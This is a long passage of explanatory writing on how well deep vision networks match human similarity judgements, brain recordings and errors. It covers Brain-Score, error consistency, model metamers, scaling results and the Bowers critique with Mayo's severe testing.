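The two Gemini models, which Google trained on text as well as images, received the three pictures with a written instruction and answered in words. Their scores are based on those answers, while the other scores are based on similarities between representations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within a point of human agreement on coarse triplets, so a network can nearly match human agreement without special training on similarity. Alignment training raised the scores of ordinary vision networks higher still, to between 66% and 69%.

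Training on more natural pictures did not close the gap between networks and people. Ecoset is a collection about the size of ImageNet, with 565 categories chosen to reflect what people encounter. In the supplement to their paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared four older convolutional networks trained on each collection and concluded that the Ecoset versions agreed with people less in most settings. But in their figures, the Ecoset versions are ahead in six of 12 comparisons, including three of the four on coarse triplets. The Ecoset networks still scored only 43% to 46% on coarse triplets, and switching from ImageNet to Ecoset lowered one network's boundary score from 92% to 64%.

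The researchers also checked whether networks were uncertain about the same triplets as people. They measured a network's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

The entropy of the three probabilities is 0 if one picture has all the probability and 1.10 if the three are equally likely. For the fox, starfish and cat, with probabilities of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, it is 0.83. For people, the researchers used response times to measure uncertainty, since people answered more slowly on triplets they disagreed about.

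The rank correlation between network uncertainty and human response time ranged from −0.01 to 0.18 on coarse triplets and from 0.05 to 0.16 on fine triplets, but was moderate on boundary triplets, at 0.21 to 0.43. Response time is a loose measure of uncertainty, because its correlation with people's disagreement was only 0.33 to 0.44. Still, before alignment training, a network's probabilities barely predicted which coarse triplets people find hard.

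### The dimensions behind the choices

Agreement scores don't show which properties produced the choices. To identify those properties, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues computed the odd-one-out choices of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels, for 20 million triplets of photographs of the THINGS objects (*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*). They then ran the same fitting program on these choices and on the 4.7 million human ones.

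The program gives each object a score on every dimension and adjusts the scores until they predict the choices:

similarity of two objects = sum over all dimensions of (first object's score × second object's score)

Scores can't be negative, and the program pushes most of them to zero, so a few dimensions describe each object. Two objects count as similar if both score highly on the same dimension. The program produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

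Two members of the laboratory rated each dimension as visual, semantic (about what a thing is or what it is for), mixed or unclear, based on its highest-scoring pictures and without knowing which system it came from. They agreed on 82% of ratings, and a third rater settled the rest. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, such as being an animal or food. The network had some semantic dimensions too, but more of its dimensions were visual, such as round, green or stringy, or mixed, such as green and organic. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captioned images.

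Even dimensions that seemed to match differed in which objects scored high. The network's nearest equivalent of the human animal dimension gave low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and wire mesh. If a cat scores 2 on such a dimension and a cage scores 1.5, the dimension adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to their similarity. In the human version the cage scores about 0, so the dimension adds almost nothing. A network that has learned which things tend to appear around animals could behave like this.

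The human and network similarity tables correlated at 0.55 overall. For many triplets, the network and people made the same choice based on different dimensions, which an agreement score would count as a success.

The contrast depends partly on the task. Adults picking the odd one out can use everything they know about the objects, while VGG-16 learned only to name them. Mahner and colleagues accept that people might rely mainly on visual features when they recognise objects quickly, so the result applies to judgements of similarity, not to all of human vision.

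### What language adds

Networks' lean towards visual dimensions matters less where the human dimensions are visual too. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, tested this with 360 photographs of rocks, 12 of each of 30 types. They asked GPT-4o and other models that accept both text and images to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, with rocks rated more similar lying closer together.

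The axes of such a space have no fixed meaning, so the researchers rotated and stretched it to match the dimensions of human perception as closely as possible. After this alignment, the rocks' positions in GPT-4o's space correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size. The correlation for red-green hue was only 0.32, but it rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave the space ten dimensions, so the ratings did contain information about hue. CLIP and a standard image classifier also recovered lightness, grain size and shininess, but very little of hue.

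The rotation can only help a network's score, so the team added a test that didn't depend on it. They put each set of positions into a standard theory of how people learn categories, in which a new rock probably belongs with the examples it most resembles. In simplified form:

chance of choosing a category = total similarity to its examples ÷ total similarity to all examples

In this model, similarity shrinks exponentially with distance. If a new item is 1 unit from one category's only example and 2 units from another's, the similarities are 0.37 and 0.14, and the item's chances of being put in each category are 73% and 27%. The researchers used the model to predict how people sorted 120 rocks into ten types. The spaces built from GPT-4o's and Llama 4's ratings gave better predictions than the space built from people's ratings.

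Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models supplied a cleaner version of the human space, which was noisy because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings. The result also doesn't contradict the one for VGG-16. People who compare unfamiliar rocks have little to go on except appearance, so the rocks don't test whether a model groups a lizard with a dog.

For scenes full of familiar things, written descriptions can match human judgements better than networks trained only on images do. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) fed human and machine-written captions for 906 photographs to language models that had never been trained on images. They then compared the resulting representations with people's judgements of how similar the photographs were. The caption representations matched those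 judgements better than the representations of vision-only networks did. They also predicted brain activity in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places almost as well as image networks did.

Language models fine-tuned to represent the meaning of whole passages matched people better than models trained only to predict the next word, and both types matched people best in their middle layers. Longer captions with more visual detail generally predicted brain activity better than short ones, so the words were mostly selecting the visual information that people care about rather than replacing it.

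Language models can also take a version of the odd-one-out test without pictures. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 openly available models 35,000 questions about 128 THINGS objects. For each question, the model chose which of two objects, such as a banjo or a car, was more similar to a third. The researchers used the answers to build a space for each model and measured how much of the human space it explained.

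Models that were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, agreed with people significantly more than models that weren't. Having larger attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the others, was also associated with closer agreement. Neither the total number of weights nor training on images as well as text made much difference.

These are correlations across models that differ in many ways at once. Instruction tuning might also help simply because a tuned model is better at answering in the required form, and the match with people depends entirely on those answers. Still, the weak effect of images suggests that text contains enough about how people group objects that pictures add little, whereas a vision network trained on narrow labels has to get the broad groups from another source.

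### Children's and adults' brains

If people's broad categories develop gradually, a network might match an adult without matching a child. In *Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults*, Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) compared networks with 16 eight-year-olds, 11 twelve-year-olds and 20 adults. Participants looked at 48 pictures of faces, toys, scenes and body parts while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare these recordings with each network, moment by moment after a picture appeared.

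CLIP's similarity structure matched that of eight-year-olds. Networks trained only on images matched children less well but matched adults robustly. To isolate what CLIP had that the other networks lacked, the researchers subtracted the part of its similarity structure that a label-trained network of the same design could explain. The remainder still had a correlation of 0.12 with the eight-year-olds' responses.

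The responses differed between ages mainly in how strongly they reflected meaning. They reflected a thing's category, and whether it was alive, about twice as strongly in adults as in children. Their match with simple properties such as brightness was weak at every age. When the researchers removed category and aliveness from the comparison, much of CLIP's match with the brain disappeared.

The study used only 48 pictures from four categories, so it can test only a few broad distinctions. Children's recordings also tend to be noisier than adults', which could exaggerate the growth in the match with age. Brightness is a weak check on this, because its match was too low at every age for any growth to show up clearly. Bersch and colleagues also say they can't isolate the effect of language on CLIP's advantage in children. They compared CLIP with a vision-only network trained on the same images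 for the same length of time and again found something extra in CLIP, but the two networks also differed in other parts of the training objective.

### Pictures that only the network recognises

All these comparisons use pictures that researchers chose, and those pictures may not show where people and networks differ most. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead used the networks to generate the test pictures in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

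Metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical. A screen can mix red and green light to produce a yellow that people can't tell from pure yellow light, because both have the same effect on the eye. Networks discard information too. A unit that averages two pixels gives 3 for the values 2 and 4, and also for 6 and 0, so later units that depend only on this one can't tell the two cases apart. Discarding information is useful when the information doesn't matter, such as the lighting on a face. How well a network models human vision depends partly on whether it discards the same information as people do.

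To make a model metamer, the researchers record the activity of one layer in response to a photograph. They start again from random noise and use gradient descent to change the noise, with the network's weights fixed, until it produces nearly the same activity. The quantity to reduce is:

mismatch = size of (activity for new image − activity for photograph) ÷ size of activity for photograph

In a network where signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones, a new image that matches the photograph at one layer also matches it at every later layer, so the network gives both the same label. The researchers kept only images that passed checks on both the match and the label.

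People then saw each image briefly and chose which of 16 categories it belonged to. They recognised metamers from the early layers, which still looked much like the original photograph. For metamers from the last layers, their accuracy was close to chance (about 6%), and many of the images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard networks tested, including some trained on very large datasets. Two networks trained to recognise speech showed the same pattern, with late-layer metamers that sounded like noise.

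Metamers from the last layers of self-supervised networks were no easier to recognise, so training with labels is not the whole cause. Training on the repainted ImageNet pictures, which greatly increased shape bias, also left metamers just as unrecognisable, so a preference for texture is not the cause either. Adversarial training helped most. It adds tiny changes to the training pictures, calculated to make the network give the wrong answer, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Metamers from these networks were much easier to recognise, though still harder than natural photographs.

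Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise a network's late-layer metamers, and those they did recognise were largely the ones that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch comes from peculiarities of each network. Ordinary benchmarks had not revealed this. Across 26 vision networks, how recognisable a network's metamers were to people was not significantly related to how well the network predicted brain responses.

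Each person may also have peculiarities of this kind, but nobody can check without reading out and matching the activity of a whole brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduced the peculiarities in networks, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them. Passing the test also proves little by itself, because a program that copied its input unchanged would pass.

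Later work shows that the result depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search that finds images much further from the original photograph. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers. So the images that a network treats as equivalent include recognisable ones as well as noise. Even so, a single unrecognisable metamer is enough to show that a network is insensitive to a difference that people notice.

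*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports the idea that metamers become unrecognisable because of the peculiarities of individual networks. Late-layer metamers made for one network were again unrecognisable. When the search switched between several networks every few steps, so that the image had to be a metamer for all of them, it could produce natural-looking, recognisable images.

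The same distinction is relevant to the tendency of networks such as VGG-16 to favour visual properties. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) reports that networks of very different design and training share some dimensions, including semantic as well as simple visual ones. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* examines 162 vision networks and finds that the shared dimensions capture what kind of thing an object is. Networks with more of these dimensions also predicted recordings from macaque IT cortex better, with a correlation of 0.74.

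## Whether more capable networks resemble people more

The differences between networks and people might shrink as networks get better at their tasks. Yamins and colleagues gave vision scientists reason to hope so in 2014, when they found that networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to predict IT responses better. That relationship held for several years.

### Brain-Score and the early evidence

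In 2018, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that made the pattern easy to follow. Anyone can submit a network, and the site scores it against private recordings and behavioural data. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes the main tests. The test for IT cortex uses 90% of 2,560 images to fit a linear mapping from the network's activity to the responses of 168 recording sites in macaques. It then measures how well the mapping predicts responses to the other 10% (neural predictivity). V1, V2 and V4 have similar tests. A behavioural test uses 240 images to check whether the network confuses the same objects as primates do.

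An early Brain-Score analysis found a correlation of 0.92 between networks' ImageNet accuracy and how well they predicted IT responses. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) note in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that the correlation was already weaker among the best networks of the time.

Networks also became more robust. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 kinds of altered picture, such as sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with noise or low contrast. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Earlier networks had done much worse than people on such pictures, but the best networks now matched or beat people on most of the 17 kinds. Training on more images helped more than using a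 newer architecture. The researchers kept the display short to limit people to one quick pass through the visual system, so people might have done better with more time.

### Failing on the same pictures

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, which measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures. It starts with the share of pictures on which two observers are either both right or both wrong, which is their observed overlap. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, chance alone produces this much overlap:

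expected overlap = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the overlap beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

If a person gets 80 of 100 pictures right and a network gets 70, the overlap expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If both are right on 62 pictures and both are wrong on 12, the observed overlap is 0.74 and the error consistency is (0.74 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. Correcting for chance matters because two observers who are each 95% accurate must overlap on at least 90% of pictures, even if they never make the same mistake.

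On pictures whose shape and texture conflict, error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. It was 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections that had a leading score on Brain-Score at the time, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.711 with each other. So a network could be among the best at predicting brain responses and still make errors almost unrelated to people's.

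The 2021 study repeated the measurement with networks trained on far more images. The table shows seven of its 52 networks, with scores averaged over the 17 kinds of altered picture.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67% | 0.252 |
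| ViT-L | 14 million | 73% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 70% | 0.237 |

CLIP made the most human-like errors of the 52 networks. Noisy Student was the most accurate, but its errors were barely more human-like than AlexNet's. On the five kinds of picture where people were still more accurate than networks, including sketches and silhouettes, the more accurate networks made more human-like errors. On the other 12, where the best networks had surpassed people, greater accuracy did not make their errors more human-like.

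Geirhos and colleagues suggest that different networks fail on the same pictures because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. On sketches, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.74 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same photographs, and only 0.44 with another ResNet-50 trained on the repainted version of ImageNet. The difference was much smaller on silhouettes, at 0.71 and 0.67.

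### The decline in predicting IT cortex

By 2023, the link between recognising objects and predicting IT responses had reversed. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys and found that networks that were more accurate on ImageNet generally predicted the responses less well. ConvNeXt Tiny, with 74.3% accuracy, predicted the responses as well as a much larger network with 84.9% accuracy. Self-supervised and adversarially trained networks showed the same trade-off. The monkeys' cells responded to faces, other objects and things that usually appear near faces, but the best-matching units of highly accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds.

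In 2025, Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre extended the analysis using Brain-Score. They found that networks predicted IT responses better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%. Networks at that level explained about half of the variation, and more accurate networks explained less. The test used the same recordings as the 2014 study, so the change came from the networks.

Brain-Score includes networks whose origins are unknown, so Linsley and colleagues also tested hundreds of networks from a public library, all of which had final training on ImageNet. They measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows for several objects in one picture, and compared it with that of five people who had classified 80% of the test pictures in a year-long experiment. They found that 111 of the networks (30%) were about as accurate as people, and four, all from the EVA family, were more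 accurate. Yet EVA-02, from 2023, predicted IT responses no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

A changepoint is the point where a trend turns. A standard way to find one is to fit two straight lines that meet, trying every possible meeting point and keeping the one with the smallest total squared error. Suppose networks with accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% have IT scores of 30, 40, 50, 45 and 40. The best single line has a total squared error of 157.5, while two lines that meet at 70% pass through every point. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst must also check that the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

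Linsley and colleagues drew their trends through the best-predicting networks at each level of accuracy, and each changepoint is a particular network. The 70% figure therefore describes the best-predicting networks available, not typical ones, and could change with a different collection of networks.

Their third comparison used ClickMe, an online game in which players teach a virtual student to recognise an object by marking the parts of a picture that identify it. The combined marks form a map of the regions people consider important. The researchers made a similar map for each network by calculating how much its decision would change if each pixel changed slightly, then smoothing the result. The correlation between the two maps measures how much the network relies on the same regions as people.

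This agreement also rose with accuracy and then fell. It was highest for an adversarially trained network whose maps captured about half of the variation in the human ones. More accurate networks relied more on other features, such as background textures and watermarks. ClickMe records what people think is important, which may differ from what their vision uses. But the marked regions help people recognise objects more than regions that merely catch the eye do.

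To look for a cause, the researchers split the networks at the changepoint and used analysis of variance to estimate how much of the difference in scores each factor accounted for. The factors included whether a network was a transformer or convolutional, its number of layers and weights, and whether its earlier training used only ImageNet, a larger set of images, or images with text. Before the changepoint, networks with higher accuracy and more training data predicted IT responses better. After it, no design or training factor explained why some networks predicted better than others.

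Linsley and colleagues conclude that the strategies behind superhuman accuracy are unrelated to those of primate vision. The analysis doesn't fully establish this, because networks in a public library differ in many ways at once, which can hide the effect of any one factor. But deep networks don't have to get worse at predicting IT responses as they become more accurate, because networks that the team trained to rely on the regions people mark did not show this trade-off.

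### Changing one factor at a time

Gokce and Schrimpf avoided the problem of mixed factors by training over 600 networks from scratch. They varied the design, the number of weights and the number of images, from one per category to all of ImageNet or Ecoset. They then fitted curves to the Brain-Score results, where C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10 trillion operations:

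neural agreement = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural agreement = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

As C grows, the last term in each formula shrinks, so neural agreement levels off at 0.48 while behavioural agreement keeps rising, very slowly, towards a perfect score of 1. Ten times as much computation removes 13% of the remaining behavioural gap, and halving the gap takes about 100,000 times as much. A perfect score is therefore an extrapolation far beyond any network Gokce and Schrimpf trained, and they warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

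Adding training images improved the match to the brain more than adding weights did, but the gain depended on the kind of image. Networks trained on photographs of places fell below the trend, and training on handwritten digits had almost no effect. Convolutional networks matched the brain better than transformers when there were few training images, but the difference faded as the number grew. Neural agreement also levelled off for networks trained without labels, so labels don't cause the plateau.

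In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) obtained a more favourable result with DINOv3, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. They trained eight versions that differed in size, amount of training or type of image. They fitted mappings from the networks to brain scans from eight people and magnetic recordings of brain activity from four.

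Network size, amount of training and type of training image all affected how closely networks matched the brain. With size and amount of training held fixed, networks trained on 10 million ordinary photographs matched the brain better than those trained on 10 million satellite images or microscope pictures of cells. Training the largest network raised its average correlation with brain scans from 0.03 to 0.09. Increasing the number of weights about 50-fold, from 21 million to 1.1 billion, reliably raised the correlation, but only from 0.096 to 0.107. The benefit of size was greater in frontal regions than in early visual cortex.

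During training, the largest network came to match V1 and other early visual areas first and the prefrontal cortex last. The later it matched an area, the more that area tends to grow between infancy and adulthood, with a correlation of 0.88 across regions. This resembles the order in which the brain matures, but all the scans came from adults, so the study can't show whether children's representations appear in the same order.

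### Judgements of similarity and image quality

In the study that introduced the fitted mapping for odd-one-out choices, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network's size and architecture had almost no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. This is consistent with the success of networks trained on a few coarse labels, and with results on the Levels dataset, where the largest of three transformers trained on ImageNet labels did worst on triplets from three different categories.

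Some brain data support a similar conclusion. In 2024, Conwell and colleagues compared many networks with human brain scans and found that training objective and images mattered more than architecture. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite, that architecture mattered more, using electrical recordings from the scalps of ten people. Two versions of ResNet-50, one trained with labels and one without, reached nearly identical correlations of 0.670 and 0.673. Transformers still predicted the recordings well in their deeper layers, while convolutional networks got worse in theirs. Conwell and colleagues had used only the best layer for each brain region, which would hide a difference that appears mainly in the deeper layers.

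Large networks match people less well on another kind of judgement, how visible a change to a picture is. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of 25 photographs, each altered in 24 ways at five strengths, with people's ratings of how visible each change was. They measured the distance between a transformer's representations of each original and its altered version, and correlated these distances with the ratings.

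Transformers agreed with people less when they were larger, when they were trained on each image more times, and when they were trained with stronger image alterations. Increasing the number of different images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of presentations stayed the same. Part of this decline in agreement is to be expected. People can recognise a blurred dog and still see the blur, but training on altered pictures trains a network to treat the blurred dog as a dog, so its representation should change little when a picture is blurred.

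### Do large networks converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even between image and text networks, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of the world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to the brain. If brains share that model, larger and better networks should match brain data more closely. The levelling off in Gokce and Schrimpf's results and the decline in Linsley and colleagues' are therefore evidence against at least this extension.

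Later tests have also narrowed the claim about networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of agreement. One compares the whole similarity structure of two networks, much as representational similarity analysis does. The other compares only close neighbours, for example by counting how many of the ten pictures most similar to a picture of a fox are the same in both networks. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the competing tests, finds that calibrating the measures removes most of the growth in whole-structure agreement with network size, but the overlap between neighbours still grows.

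Neighbour overlap falls sharply when researchers test with many more pictures. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes this at least partly to keeping the number of neighbours fixed. The ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 pictures are the closest 1%, but among a million they are the closest 0.001%, so the larger test requires agreement about much finer differences.

Networks can also be similar without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found a whole-structure score of 0.864 between randomly initialised models, but only 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the similarity therefore comes from their shared transformer design. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also don't agree on what the common representation would be. Networks that resemble each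 other also don't necessarily resemble people. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 made very similar errors, but neither made errors much like a person's.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. More accurate networks almost always score higher on Brain-Score's behavioural test. Error consistency corrects for accuracy, so Noisy Student could be the most accurate network of 2021 and still score poorly on it. A network does better on a test of image quality if it is sensitive to changes that it must ignore for recognition. A network could therefore improve on the first measure and get worse on the other two.

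The studies also use different networks. Linsley and colleagues used a public library that includes networks engineers had trained to human accuracy or beyond, with many kinds of data and training methods. Gokce and Schrimpf mostly trained standard designs on up to about 1.5 million images, and included nothing like EVA-02. The levelling off in their networks is compatible with the decline in the library's networks if something in the newer training methods causes the decline, though Linsley and colleagues couldn't identify any single method responsible. Raugel and colleagues studied only one family of networks, so their results may not apply to others.

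The brain data differ too. Brain-Score's IT test uses 168 sites in macaques. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) used recordings that covered many positions in each picture, but only 14 pictures per monkey. Raugel and colleagues averaged over scans of much of the human brain, including frontal regions, where larger networks gained most. A larger network could therefore get worse at predicting IT cells and still score higher on average across the brain. Scans also pool the activity of many cells at each measurement point, which can hide mismatches that recordings from individual cells would reveal.

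## What it shows when a network predicts human responses

The studies in the last section disagree about which networks score highest, but most of them treat a higher score as a sign that a network sees more as people do. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. Networks predict people's choices and brain responses better than rival models do.
2. The model that predicts best is the best account of how people see.
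3. So people see in much the same way as those networks.

### Two clocks

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, which first appeared in 2022, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues borrow an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two have entirely different mechanisms.

Suppose the mechanical clock has a pendulum, and the only other predictor of its readings is a sundial. The digital clock predicts them much better than the sundial, so it is the best predictor. It is still a bad account of how the pendulum clock works, because anyone who took the digital clock apart would find a quartz crystal and a chip, and would learn nothing about weights and gears. Comparing the two clocks' readings every hour for a year in the same room would not reveal that they work differently.

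Taking a pendulum clock and a digital clock up a mountain would show that they work differently. Gravity is slightly weaker at altitude, so at 3,000 metres the pendulum clock loses about 40 seconds a day, while the digital clock keeps time. The test works because it changes something that affects only one of the mechanisms.

Photographs can hide a difference in the same way, because people who go by shape and a network that goes by texture will agree whenever the two cues point to the same category.

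### How secure the networks' lead is

Bowers and colleagues accept that networks score highest on the usual tests, but they give reasons to put little weight on those scores. When they wrote, Brain-Score's tests of IT cortex drew on only three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. The leaderboard also had two tests of V1, and networks' scores on the two correlated at only 0.42. One network scored 0.783 on the first, placing it in the top ten, and 0.245 on the second, placing it outside the top 110.

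The best network also leads the others by only a small margin. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) compared nine designs and found that all of them predicted responses in human inferior temporal (IT) cortex well once trained and fitted to the brain data. According to Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, hundreds of networks now predict responses in higher visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of one another. When models with such different designs and training are nearly tied, being the best predictor is only weak evidence that a model is right.

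Brain-Score also leaves out some rival theories. In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman proposed that people recognise an object from its simple solid parts, such as cylinders and bricks, and how they fit together. John Hummel and Biederman turned the theory into a working network in 1992. The theory explains many experimental results about human recognition, but the network can't take a photograph as input, so it has no Brain-Score. Bowers and colleagues regard this as a bias, but the exclusion is partly fair, because getting from an image to its parts is a large share of what vision does, and the theory doesn't cover that step.

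### High scores from the wrong mechanism

Researchers can check whether the model that predicts best is the right one by replacing the brain with a network whose workings they know. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023) treated one network's activity as if it were brain recordings and tested whether the standard comparisons would identify which network it came from. The comparisons' success varied a lot and depended partly on factors unrelated to the network's design, such as the choice of images. Avitan and Golan found a similar problem with odd-one-out choices.

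In an experiment that Bowers and colleagues describe, Marin Dujmović and others went further by building a network that is certainly wrong as a model of vision. They added to each training photograph a small patch of pixels whose position gave away the category, and the network learned to classify by the patch instead of the object. They then compared the network's similarity structure with that of macaque IT cortex.

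The score depended on where they put the patches. If IT cortex treats two categories as similar, placing their patches close together makes the network treat them as similar too. With patches arranged to mirror the distances in IT cortex, the network matched the monkeys about as well as one pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the same photographs without patches. In unpublished work by the same group, networks with fitted mappings also predicted IT responses much better when the test images contained the patches, wherever the patches were.

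The experiment shows that a network's score doesn't rule out this explanation, but because the patches were added deliberately, it doesn't show that ordinary networks get their scores this way. Shape and texture go together in natural photographs much as patch and category did in the experiment, so a network could use texture to predict the responses of cells that respond to shape.

Bowers and colleagues suggest another possible source of high scores. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found in 2022 that networks predict visual cortex better when their representations vary along more independent directions, whatever their design or training. In such a network, a fitted mapping has more directions to combine when predicting brain responses. But cortex may also have representations of this kind, in which case the network would really resemble it in this respect.

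### Experiments that change one thing

Bowers and colleagues instead recommend a method that is common in psychology. A researcher changes one property of the pictures, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether people and the model respond to the change in the same way. Brain-Score includes some data of this kind, such as the 17 kinds of altered picture that Geirhos and colleagues tested, but it averages over them, so the score doesn't show the effect of each alteration.

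One such experiment concerns the arrangement of an object's parts. People and networks learn new categories from labelled examples, without being told that the category depends on how the parts fit together. Both then do well on new objects with the same arrangement. When the researchers swap the upper and lower parts, people usually decide that the object belongs to a different category, but the network doesn't change its answer. The network had learned only the parts, which the researchers couldn't tell from its results before the swap.

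A controlled experiment is also more useful than a prediction score when a model fails. If an experiment shows that a network classifies by texture where people go by shape, we know the network needs a change that makes it use shape. Something is also wrong with a network that explains 50% of the variation in IT cortex, but we can't tell from that score whether the cause is the training images, the design or the learning rule.

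Bowers and colleagues concluded in 2022 that networks explain almost no findings from psychology. That was a strong claim even then, since Kubilius and colleagues had found in 2016 that networks explained human judgements of shape that earlier models mostly missed. Some newer networks also pass tests that earlier ones failed, such as the three-dimensional shape experiments that bonnen and colleagues used. But networks have done worse than their prediction scores would suggest on controlled tests, including those with silhouettes, broken outlines and metamers.

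### Replies from researchers who use networks

In a reply published with the critique in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and others argued that networks are a language for stating many hypotheses about how the brain computes, so a bad result for one network refutes only that network. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to abandon networks altogether. But it doesn't support the claim that networks are good models of human vision, because only particular networks, not the language, make predictions that can be right or wrong about people.

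James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others defended public benchmarks, arguing that a theory of vision has to work on images and that a shared set of tests lets anyone compare theories on equal terms. Networks still lead on those tests, and the critics have no rival model that can recognise a photograph. That is a reason to keep working with networks, but it is not evidence that they are right, just as a digital clock would not explain a pendulum clock any better if nobody had thought of pendulums. Critics could also submit their controlled experiments as benchmarks, provided the effect of each experimental change was scored separately.

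Linsley and Serre attribute the failures to training data and learning algorithms, which engineers can change. Consistent with this, training on repainted photographs made networks classify by shape, and training networks on the regions that people consider important removed the trade-off between accuracy and how well they predicted IT cortex. But correcting a flaw does not always change a network deeply. Malhotra and colleagues found that networks trained to have a shape bias dropped it when a new task rewarded some other feature, and training on repainted photographs left late-layer metamers as unrecognisable as before.

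In their response, Bowers and colleagues accepted that networks will have an important part in modelling human vision, and welcomed the commentators' agreement that psychology should have one too. They still disagreed about what models are for, how to judge a match with people, and the value of other kinds of model. They also blamed hype for many unjustified claims of similarity.

### Severe testing

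In a 2023 paper, Bowers and others restated the argument using a principle from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. Data support a claim, on this principle, only if the test could have shown the claim to be false. Mayo (2026) applies the weakest form of the principle in a January blog post, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. In this form, agreement between the data and a claim is poor evidence for the claim if the method had practically no chance of finding flaws in it, even if they existed.

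The claim being tested is that a network uses features or mechanisms like people's. Mayo requires a test that would probably show the claim to be false if it were false. Comparing the clocks once an hour in one room fails this requirement because it could not reveal that one had no pendulum. Swapping the upper and lower parts of an object meets it, since a network that had learned how the parts are arranged would have changed its answer.

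Mayo also writes that altering a network until its answers match people's does not restore the claim that the network and people track the same things. The altered network is a new model and needs its own test.

Bowers replied to the post with the recent example of Centaur, a language model trained further on people's responses in psychology experiments. It predicted people's behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers and others then changed the material they gave it. In a test of short-term memory, where people can repeat about seven digits, Centaur often recalled 256 correctly. In a test of reaction time, it would give accurate responses with a reaction time of one millisecond if asked to.

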